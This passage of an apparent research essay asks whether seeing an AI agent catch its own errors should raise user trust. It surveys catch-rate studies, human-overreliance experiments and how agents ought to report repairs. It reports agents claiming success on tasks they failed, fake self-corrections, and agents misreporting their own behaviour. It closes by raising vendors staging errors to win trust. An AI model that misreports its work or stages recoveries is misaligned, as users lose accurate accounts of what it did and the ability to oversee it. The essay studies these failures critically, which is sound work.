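For the user with uniform beliefs, expected *f* is 1/12 × 1/2 = 4.2% after ten clean tasks and 2/12 × 1/3 = 5.6% if one of the ten included a caught error. This user should trust the agent less after seeing the recovery than after seeing no failure. For the user who expected errors, the figures are 4/30 × 1/2 = 6.7% and 5/30 × 1/3 = 5.6%, so a recovery paradox would be justified. (The matching 5.6% figures are a coincidence.) Both users also expect fewer wrong results after the recovery than before the first task, which is another reason a before-and-after comparison can't test for a paradox.

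Watching the agent is not enough to justify a paradox. Suppose a user starts with uniform beliefs and sees *m* errors, learning each time whether the agent caught the error. Then *a* = 1 + *m* and *α* + *β* = 2 + *m*, so *a* is always smaller. For a recovery to be good news, the user needs separate information about how often the agent errs, such as a published error rate or a general reputation for mistakes. Such information may be fairly common, since many people have heard that AI makes mistakes.

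The model leaves out that better agents probably make fewer errors and also catch a larger share of them. If so, an error also suggests a lower catch rate. The model also assumes that a caught error does no further harm and that the agent's next tasks are like its previous ones.

### Errors that look like clean runs

The biggest simplification is that the user checks every result. If they don't, a silent error looks the same as a clean run, and all they can count is visible recoveries, which happen at the rate *v* = *ec*. The rate of wrong results is then *f* = *v*(1 − *c*)/*c*, which depends heavily on the unknown catch rate. All three agents in this table visibly recover from an error in 10% of tasks:

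| Catch rate | Error rate | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |

An observer can't tell how reliable an agent is by counting its recoveries, because an agent that rarely recovers in front of its user may rarely make errors or may rarely notice the ones it makes.

The two users from the earlier example would learn much less from ten tasks if they checked none of the results. The chance of seeing a recovery on any task is *ec*, and averaging over the possible values of *e* and *c* gives these expected rates of wrong results:

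| Starting beliefs | Before any task | Ten tasks, no recovery seen | Ten tasks, one recovery seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform for *e* and *c* | 25% | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| Beta(4, 16) for *e*, uniform for *c* | 10% | 11.8% | 9.5% |

Ten smooth tasks give a user with uniform beliefs almost no information. They should make a user who expects errors slightly more worried, because some errors have probably gone unseen. For both users, a recovery changes the estimate in the same direction as before, but the expected rate of wrong results is much higher than if they had checked.

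*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside a project folder. Its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first visible sign of trouble came 21 steps later, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the project. Until then, it would have seemed to an observer to be making steady progress.

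An agent's own account of its work may not expose such errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished reported success on 75.8% of the tasks they failed. The rate of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models.

Even an automatic test of the result can miss an error. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), agents took over AppWorld tasks just after an error. They passed the task's test 84 times, but in 40 of those cases the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, was still there.

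### How many of their own errors do agents catch?

Estimates of the catch rate vary widely by task and model. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate a computer or browse the web. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and from 32.8% in web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

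Dokme and colleagues found far lower rates. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in tasks such as phone support and banking, and had 12 models continue from the point immediately after each error. Without help, the models corrected 2% of the errors on average. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% of the 75 it faced. Some of the errors could not be fixed, but 57 had a known fix. Of those 57, 37 came from outside AppWorld, and nine of the 12 models corrected none of these 37 unless they received a repair plan. Telling a model that it had made an error, or where, usually made no difference.

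These two studies differ in how noticeable the errors were. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, and the next page made the mistake obvious. In *SecondChance*, an agent that turned on roaming for the wrong phone line got a message confirming that the change had succeeded. Most models in *SecondChance* also inherited an error from another model, which may be easier or harder to spot than one of their own. The 2% in *SecondChance* is therefore not an estimate of the share of all their errors that agents catch.

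*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested the effect of visibility by making agents' tools fail in different ways. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. A user might see such an agent "correct" a result that was already right and count that as a recovery.

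An agent that notices a quiet failure may still fail to fix it. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied online data services that return an empty list instead of an error message when a search uses a term they don't recognise. Of the 94 runs that ended with an empty list, the agents retried in 11 by guessing synonyms, such as "cybersecurity" for "information security", but never found the accepted term. In 28% of cases, the agent confidently but wrongly told the user that nothing matched.

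When an agent appears to catch its own errors, it may often be relying on its surroundings to reveal them. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents failed to notice the error through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of their tasks because a failed test or error message alerted them. An agent that fixes its code after a failed test may do much worse at making a booking, where no test exists.

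The catch rate therefore varies with the kind of error, and the recoveries that users see come mostly from the errors that are easiest to catch. An agent might make an obvious error in 10% of tasks and always fix it, but make a subtle error in another 10% and never notice it. Its user would see it recover from every visible error and still get a wrong result in one task out of ten.

Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. It may thus be reasonable to trust an agent that has recovered once to recover from similar errors, though some types may just be easier to fix. The agents also kept making errors of a type they had already fixed, so the repair had not removed the cause.

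Language models can also miss an error in their own writing that they would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it by how much less successful a model is at correcting its own errors than identical errors from another source. The shortfall averaged 64.5% across the open models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that adding the word "Wait" to a model's output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A vendor could therefore make a small change, which users never see, that considerably alters how often an agent catches its own errors.

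### Do more corrections mean a worse result?

A user who has just watched an agent fix something may also wonder whether to trust that particular result. Zhao and colleagues analysed 1,794 coding runs, of which 610 succeeded. In 71% of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent recovered from at least one error. All 1,184 failed runs contained an error that decided the outcome. So about 1,617 runs contained an error, and only 27% of those succeeded. In the model's terms, counting whole runs instead of individual errors, *e* was about 90%, *c* about 27% and *f* 66%. The agents ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones should do better.

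Signs of trouble, such as error messages, were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). The agent acted on at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs. In failed runs, it did so before recovery became impossible only 37% of the time. Successful recoveries were shorter, with a median of 5 steps compared with 12 for failed attempts. A quick repair in response to a clear error message is therefore a better sign than a long series of attempted fixes.

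Fixing some errors helps little if others remain. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. The researchers could identify every error afterwards, but a user who sees one repair can't tell whether it was the only one needed.

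Harder tasks produce more errors and more failures, so comparing runs on different tasks can make corrections look worse than they are. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found that the link between length and failure reversed after controlling for task difficulty. Agents that spent more effort on testing their work succeeded more often, so some of the extra steps in a long run may be careful checks.

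Researchers can control for difficulty better with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by having a model answer the same question many times. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 attempts per question from each of ten models, on problems in mathematics and science. Attempts with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be correct, for every model in both subjects. Most models were also less accurate when a larger share of an attempt's text reviewed earlier steps, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate on mathematics when it reviewed more.

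Feng and colleagues also tested whether abandoned steps cause wrong answers. When they deleted a failed line of reasoning from an incorrect attempt and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that a mistake can keep influencing a model after it changes course. An agent that cancels a wrong booking may likewise carry part of the misunderstanding into the next one.

Much of what looks like self-correction in reasoning models leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after their first answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these further passes ended with the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

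Some apparent corrections are not real. *FoE* (2026) found that in a model's first solution to a problem, 67.1% of its responses to an error were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. In later solutions, true corrections were no longer the most common response. A model can also abandon a correct answer. According to *ARBOR* (2026), in between a sixth and a third of failed attempts, the model had written a complete, correct solution before trying again, though most attempts that continued past a correct solution still ended correctly.

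On balance, a correction is a mildly bad sign for the result, compared with an attempt at the same task that truly had no errors. This evidence comes mainly from mathematics and science problems and from models released in 2025, and it concerns a model's written working, where the model may abandon an idea before acting on it. A cancellation notice for the wrong car is much better evidence that an agent fixed its error than a line of reasoning that begins "let me check again".

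### Would the agent recover next time?

An agent that recovers once may not do so again, because language models give different responses to the same request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. An observer learns almost nothing about outcome consistency from a single recovery.

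The gap between occasional and consistent success can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested several models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, so someone who saw only its best run on each task would think it nearly perfect, but its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts, and its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 46.89%.

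Similarly, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. A test that runs each task once can't distinguish those 12 from the rest.

Even the best models are less reliable on easy questions than their accuracy on a single try suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. It could be larger for agents, since these questions took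 a single reply and an agent's task takes many steps.

The error-rate and catch-rate model also shows how much evidence a user would need to judge an agent's catch rate. After one caught error, a user who began with a uniform belief about the catch rate should expect it to be about 67%, but it could easily be 30% or 95%. To be 95% sure that it is above 90%, the user would have to see the agent catch 28 errors in a row. If the agent errs on one task in ten, that means checking the results of about 280 tasks, and the vendor may well replace the agent's underlying model before then.

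## Do users rely on recovering agents more than they should?

Few users will see an agent catch 28 errors in a row, so most must decide how much to rely on it with far less evidence. Experiments suggest that after a machine makes an error, people's stated trust stays low for longer than its record justifies, but that they often keep relying on it. Most of this evidence again comes from machines that never repaired their errors.

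### One wrong answer in twenty

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. The third answer was wrong. After each answer, participants rated their overall trust in the model and the reliability of that answer. Trust dropped immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than the reliability ratings. Participants' comments showed lasting distrust, although the later answers were accurate.

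Each participant also received one of three kinds of help: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered in the same way in all three groups, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Since everyone got help, the comparison can't show whether all three kinds worked equally well or none worked.

The results suggest that participants trusted the model too little. It was right 95% of the time, and participants could see that its later answers were good. Someone who rates each new answer as reliable but still distrusts the model expects it to do worse than it has been doing.

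Some delay is reasonable, though. A rating of one answer can return to normal at once, but overall trust should reflect the whole record. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how accurate the model is (a uniform belief, as in the model of error and catch rates). Their estimate would be 75% after two correct answers and 60% after the error, then return to 75% by the sixth answer and reach 91% by the twentieth. A sensible observer's trust would also recover gradually, so only distrust that persists near the end is hard to justify.

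The study can't show how large the undertrust was, because participants rated their trust rather than estimating the model's accuracy. Some may have trusted the model too much at the start, so part of the drop in trust may have been a correction. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may permanently damage calibration, but 20 trivia questions are too few to show that. Participants had nothing to delegate, so the results concern trust, not reliance.

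Another experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), found nearly the opposite. Trust fell after people worked with a robot that made no errors, rose after a failure, and rose again later. The pattern was the same in every condition. Because every group saw a failure, the experiment can't show that the failure caused the rise.

### The robot in the smoke

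The best-known evidence that people rely on a machine after seeing it fail comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and it performed badly for half of them. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which in some cases went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. This resembles a visible recovery, since the robot made an obvious error but completed the task.

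Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had entered through. All 26 went the way it pointed.

The researchers also tried more blatant failures. In some sessions the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In others it pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture during the emergency. Gizmodo reported that two of the six people in that version went into the room, two waited beside the robot and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards they would not trust the robot again.

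*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives combined figures for the main experiment and these extra tests. After a failure, 27 of 29 people followed the robot or stood by it, compared with 13 of 13 where it had not failed. These figures cannot show a recovery paradox, because reliance was already at its maximum without a failure. But they show that a recent, obvious error hardly reduced reliance.

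It is less clear whether this was overtrust. Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. But some thought the smoke was part of the experiment or did not feel in immediate danger. Many did not notice the exit sign, so they may have followed the robot because they saw no other way out. Participants could also reasonably have thought that an emergency robot might have information about where the fire was, even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms.

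When asked about trust, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think that participants based this answer on what they had just done. If so, the answers do not measure trust independently of participants' behavior, and they are little evidence of how the robot's earlier error had affected participants' opinion of it.

### Using a robot without trusting it

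Two online experiments separate trust from reliance more clearly. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, with the choice each time of using a robot guide. In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In the second, 129 people had to escape a building in a simulated emergency, and they "survived" only if they got out in time.

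An efficient robot went straight to the exit. A poor one either took a long, winding route or stopped in a corner with no exit. The table shows what people who used the robot in the first round did and said in the second.

| Experiment | First round | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Efficient | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Poor | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency | Efficient | 97% | 90% |
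| Emergency | Poor | about 50% | about 37% |

In the experiment with money at stake, poor guidance halved the share of people who said they trusted the robot but had only a small, non-significant effect on how many used it. In the simulated emergency, trust and use both fell sharply. Neither experiment alone is enough to conclude whether reliance generally outlasts trust.

People in the bonus experiment probably relied on the poor robots too much. The instructions said that people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and $0.50 without a robot. On those figures, a robot is worth using only if it has a better than even chance of guiding well. Someone who knew only that the robot had failed once should put that chance at about one in three. Yet 42 of the 60 people who had a poor robot chose it again, and it guided them just as poorly the second time.

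Their comments suggest a less worrying explanation, however. Of the 20 people who used a poor robot again without saying they trusted it, 12 did so out of curiosity. Others thought a robot's help was better than none. With only a dollar at stake, people had little to lose by trying the robot again. New users of an AI agent may likewise give it another task just to see what it does.

The bonus experiment also offers a rough comparison between a robot that recovers and one that does not. The robot that took the winding route found the exit, but the one that stopped in the corner never did. For each robot, 21 of 30 participants used it again and 12 of 30 said they trusted it. However, the winding route took about 90 seconds, and the bonus had run out by then. People may trust a robot that recovers too late to save the outcome no more than one that fails.

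### Later tests of the emergency robots

Virtual and physical experiments have produced conflicting results. Before the staged fire, the researchers ran a virtual version in which a robot got lost on the way to a meeting room and then offered to lead people out of the building. Far fewer people followed it after it had got lost. The researchers expected the same result with real smoke but found nearly the opposite. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that people who feel they are in real danger may hand over responsibility to the robot.

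A later virtual experiment found a smaller effect of errors, but one that depended on what else people could see. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes the results for a robot that led people all the way to the exit:

| | Robot made no mistake earlier | Robot made a mistake earlier |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% followed | 60% followed |
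| Crowd running the other way | 45% followed | under 12% followed |

The earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points when nothing contradicted its directions, but by at least 33 points when a crowd was running the other way. People seem to have remembered the mistake but acted on it mainly when they had other guidance. Users of AI agents may behave similarly. Someone who has seen an agent book the wrong car may still accept its next quote if they have no other price to compare it with.

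Wagner reports that physical experiments meant to confirm the simulation studies have had mixed results, and that participants' recorded movements often conflict with what they say about their behaviour. For these reasons, the striking 26 out of 26 result from one set-up should not be treated as an estimate of how many people would follow faulty machines in general.

People may also do what a robot asks even when they suspect it. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen participants identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Obedience is poor evidence of trust here, as it was with the home robot that asked people to pour orange juice into a plant pot.

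### Why behaviour can lag behind trust

Reliance is often a yes-or-no decision, so a gradual change in trust may not affect it. In the earlier example, checking a result took 4 minutes and an uncaught error wasted an hour, so skipping the check made sense only if the agent was more than 93.3% reliable (1 − 4/60). A user whose estimate falls from 99% to 95% trusts the agent less but still has no reason to check. If the estimate falls from 95% to 92%, a smaller change, the same user should start checking every result.

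How much people should rely on an agent also depends on their alternatives. A person who thinks an agent is right only 70% of the time may sensibly use it for a first draft if doing the work alone takes all day. They rely on it too much if they then accept the draft as though the agent were right 95% of the time. How often people accept an agent's wrong results is therefore a better measure of misplaced trust than how often they return to it.

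### How people supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents often accept wrong results, especially when nothing visibly goes wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, had a defect that the automated checks missed in others, and failed the checks in the rest. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often overlooked the defects that the checks had missed, while feeling highly confident. Some of their own checks were too generic to reveal the defect, and they sometimes misread evidence of it.

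This is better evidence of overreliance than the robot experiments provide, because the researchers knew which results were wrong. The study also suggests that visible errors can make people more careful. In interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment, one person recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Another examined an agent's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

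On this evidence, a user who sees an agent err and recover might check its later work more than a user who has seen only clean runs, even if both trust it equally. But Dissanayake and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra scrutiny lasts beyond the immediate failure. The visible failures in their study also left the user with a problem to solve. When an agent repairs a failed check itself, the user ends up seeing a passing check, which may reassure rather than alarm them.

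Watching an agent work can replace checking its work afterwards. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) studied developers who could follow a coding agent's actions live. For 23% of their prompts, they treated following along as enough validation and did not verify the code changes or the agent's explanations. They seldom reviewed how the agent had gathered information about their code, doing so for only 7% of its responses. These figures do not show how often the unchecked work was wrong, and leaving correct work unchecked does no harm.

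A self-correction may be especially persuasive to someone watching live, because it looks like checking. A developer who sees the agent run a test, find a fault and fix it may feel that someone has already reviewed the code. But the agent mostly repairs the errors that are easiest to catch, so its repairs are weak evidence that no subtler defect remains.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people trusted the output of PISTA, a spreadsheet agent, more because they had watched it take shape, not because it was more accurate. This may not be overtrust, because participants also caught errors using their own knowledge of the subject, and those who checked more carefully trusted the output more. Trust based on such checking is usually well founded, but watching alone may not justify trust.

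Trust ratings alone cannot show whether users rely on an agent more than they should. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists worked with a research agent that sometimes made errors and corrected itself. They rated how much different kinds of information increased their trust. The agent's plain-language explanations averaged 3.90, its code 3.62 and checks by an AI reviewer 3.11. Each average comes from ten or fewer people, and not always the same ones. The study did not measure whether the checks helped anyone find an error. Eight participants had trouble following what the agent was doing.

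People who say they distrust an AI do not always check its work. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT sometimes said they did not trust it, one of them specifically for complicated graphs. But they rarely verified its output, and tended to respond only after something seemed to go wrong. Stated trust was also a poor guide to behaviour in the maze with a bonus.

Professional developers can be more thorough. Those interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) described checking an agent's work in several ways until they were confident in it. One developer started with the number of tests passed. When they found a problem, they gave the agent new instructions or fixed it themselves, often because doing it themselves was quicker. But people may overstate in interviews how carefully they check, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also felt confident when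 they missed defects.

Errors lower trust when people notice them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning that accompanied a model's answers. People who flagged an error reported much less trust than people who missed it, whose misplaced trust stayed close to the level for error-free reasoning. An agent that visibly corrects one error but leaves another unnoticed could therefore gain trust from the correction without losing trust over the remaining error.

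An agent's dishonest or mistaken reports can reduce trust once users discover them. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web-browsing agents, found that trust could collapse when an agent misreported its own behaviour, though this observation comes from two participants. It suggests that people judge an agent's account of an error separately from the error itself.

These studies show that users of AI agents overrely on work that looks finished. None of them randomly assigned people to see either a self-correction or a clean run and then counted how many wrong results each group accepted, so it remains untested whether a visible recovery makes overreliance worse by reassuring people or better by alerting them.

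### When trust in one ability spreads to another

A user can also rely too much on an agent because it is good at something else. Lu Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, discusses this problem in cars where an AI agent both talks to the driver and helps drive. The same voice might recommend a route, explain a hazard and ask the driver to take back control. Because these abilities share one interface and one memory of past conversations, the driver may find it hard to judge them separately.

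Suppose such a car handles a lane change badly, then explains what happened, answers the driver's questions patiently and mentions the problem on the next trip. Feng warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore acceptance before the driving improves. The conversation would give the driver no new evidence that the car can change lanes.

Feng argues that confidence in a car's advice could spread to its driving, but presents this as a mechanism to investigate and notes that it may not happen. A driver might welcome the car's route suggestions and still refuse to let it attempt a difficult manoeuvre.

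Experiments give mixed evidence on whether distrust spreads from one system or task to another. People who saw one automated system make errors also trusted similar, independent systems less. But in the banking chatbot experiment, a breakdown on one task had little effect on trust in the chatbot's help with a later one. Neither experiment tested whether an agent's fluent conversation makes people trust its unrelated skills.

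The risk seems greater for general-purpose agents than for a car, because they write fluently whatever the task. For example, a hypothetical agent might explain its mistakes accurately 95% of the time but make correct bookings only 75% of the time. A user who judged it 85% reliable at both tasks would undertrust its explanations by 10 points and overtrust its bookings by 10. If a good explanation of a failed booking then raised that estimate to 90%, the user would judge the explanations more accurately but overtrust the bookings by 15 points.

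Feng proposes testing whether trust has spread by varying the quality of a car's advice and the quality of its driving separately, then observing what people delegate and how closely they monitor it. Researchers could run an equivalent test on a booking agent by varying how well it explains a failed booking, holding its booking accuracy constant, and counting how many wrong bookings users later accept.

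## How should an agent report its mistakes and repairs?

Developers decide how much users see of an agent's mistakes and repairs. An agent can show every error and fix as it happens, summarise them at the end, or deliver only the result. At O'Hare, the user could have watched the agent book and cancel a car, read two sentences about it afterwards, or received only the quotes.

### Show everything, summarise, or deliver only the result

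The best argument for showing users everything an agent does is oversight. A user who sees the agent filling in a booking form can stop it before it makes the booking. Users also don't have to rely on the agent's account, which matters because agents often report success on tasks they have failed. But a full record is long. One participant in the *CRiDiT* study wanted a risk analysis to be as complete as possible but did not "have the energy to read everything". People who watch an agent work also sometimes assume that watching it is the same as checking its work.

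Delivering only the result avoids clutter and can also prevent false impressions, since the number of repairs a user sees is a poor guide to reliability. If an agent writes a clumsy sentence and deletes it, the user loses nothing by not knowing. But the user needs to know if the agent made a mistaken booking and cancelled it, because this may leave a hold on their card or a fee to pay. Hiding the cancellation would also make the agent appear to have made no error.

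A summary can keep the errors that matter and leave out the rest. But the agent writes the summary, so it will omit silent errors and may describe the others too favorably. Developers can reduce this problem by having ordinary software list the bookings, cancellations and payments from the record of the agent's actions, and by keeping the full record for anyone who wants to check.

For most tasks, it seems best for the agent to summarize its mistakes and repairs, provide the full record alongside the summary, and alert the user immediately when the user can still prevent harm. The summary should include an error if it changed anything outside the agent's own drafts, or if knowing about it would change what the user checks.

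### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, includes honesty and transparency as one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, an agent that booked a car by mistake should not claim that it only collected quotes.

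The Spec also contains the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which seems to cover an unwanted booking. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision moved this principle from the highest level of authority to a level that users can override. A user could therefore tell an agent not to mention bookings it had cancelled. Mowshowitz regrets this but cites an assessment by the AI model Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference.

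Under the same version, a model should make its actions clear to the people who oversee it and flag any evidence of its own misalignment. It should also "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. An agent that suspected the rental site was a simulation should still treat the booking as real.

Earlier versions had a separate category for execution errors, in which a model understands a task but carries it out badly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) suggested reducing their impact through measures such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. The current version combines these errors with misaligned goals in a broader category of failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the two separate. The experiment with the virtual soldiers supports separating them in reports to users, since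 students forgave a partner that admitted an error but not one that had knowingly taken a risk. A report should make clear whether the agent misread the request or deliberately departed from it.

An agent's report should begin with anything the agent could not undo. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar distinction about AI development as a whole, though not about how Claude should report its mistakes. It argues that humanity does not need to get every part of the transition to powerful AI right, but must avoid mistakes it cannot recover from.

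Written rules do not show how models behave. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new training methods.

### Corrections in the CRiDiT testbed

It is unclear whether users trust an agent more or less after it corrects itself. The *CRiDiT* study, published in September 2026, had 15 people use a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden operator planted flaws in some answers and had the chatbot correct or explain others. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and gave ratings, and the software combined the decision and the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 1. The decision carried about 85% of the weight, so the score measures reliance more than trust.

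| What the chatbot did | Steps | Trust score rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected an answer | 9 | 5 | +0.034 |
| Added an explanation | 10 | 7 | +0.046 |
| Stated its uncertainty or limits | 2 | 2 | +0.130 |

After corrections, the trust score rose on 5 of 9 steps and fell on 3. These counts are too small to show a tendency either way, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 73% of the time if a correction were equally likely to raise or lower trust. The operator also chose when to step in, and 8 of 21 interventions came within two steps of a drop in trust, so some of the increases might have happened anyway.

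The study suggests that a correction may lower trust when it reveals a flaw the user had missed. Participants seemed to miss many flaws, since their scores stayed the same on 16 of the 25 occasions when the operator made an answer worse. This is a reason for agents to report their errors, but vendors have reason to worry that doing so will lower trust. A correction can also contain a new problem. One participant working on a legal task found an inconsistency in a corrected answer, and the trust score fell from 0.695 to 0.650. It rose to 0.737 after the chatbot added an explanation.

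*CRiDiT* recommends corrections when users trust a system too much, because corrections narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness in all six such cases. However, the scoring method largely guaranteed this result. The operator recorded each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, and the gap narrowed mainly because this raised the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness. Users' own trust rose in three of the six cases.

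### Helping users decide what to check

General warnings seem to do little. When the testbed classified a participant as trusting the chatbot too much, it displayed the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." Shown alone, this message left the trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. The score also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps where trust was well calibrated and the design called for no warning. A warning could still work without changing trust, because someone might read it, check the answer, find it correct and accept it. The study did not measure how often people checked.

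Success rates by task type would tell users where to direct their checking. Suppose an agent gets 97% of 800 price quotes right but only 70% of 200 billing disputes, which makes 91.6% overall. As in the earlier example, a check takes 4 minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour. A user who knows only the overall rate should check everything, because an unchecked result costs about 5 minutes on average. That takes 4,000 minutes. A user who knows both rates should check only the disputes, which takes 800 minutes, and accept 24 wrong quotes, which waste 1,440. The total is 2,240 minutes, a saving of more than 29 hours. (These figures are invented.)

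The rates have to come from tasks like the one the user is doing. *CRiDiT* started every session with an estimated trustworthiness of 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Participants' starting trust was between 0.540 and 0.746, so the software classified all 15 as trusting the chatbot too little before they had asked it anything. Its standard message in such cases was that users could rely on the system. The study concludes that the starting estimate should come from performance on the kind of task at hand, or that the software should make no judgement until it has enough evidence.

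Vendors should also publish the number of tasks behind each rate, since 9 successes out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000. Someone also needs to check a sample of the runs that showed no errors. Otherwise undetected errors count as successes, and the published rate is too high.

Statements of uncertainty are useful if they differ from one result to another. An agent that adds "I may be wrong" to every quote doesn't help the user choose which to check. If it gives one price a 95% chance of being right and another 60%, and such estimates are usually accurate, the user can check the second price. Both statements of uncertainty in the *CRiDiT* study were followed by higher trust, which suggests that admitting limits need not put users off, but two cases are too few to prove it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version of the Spec added a section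 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

An agent can also list what it checked and what it did not. This seems promising because it points to a specific gap, such as a fee the agent never looked up. *CRiDiT* did not test such lists, but its participants often mentioned sources and reasoning among what mattered most to them. The main risk is that an agent may claim checks it never made. A list is more credible if each check links to a record, such as a test result or a cancellation number.

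### Could an agent gain by staging its errors?

If recoveries pleased users, a vendor could profit from adding errors that its agent was certain to fix. Staged recoveries can deceive people. Some participants thought that the robot BERT2 and the chatbot Drew could learn, although researchers had scripted both recoveries.

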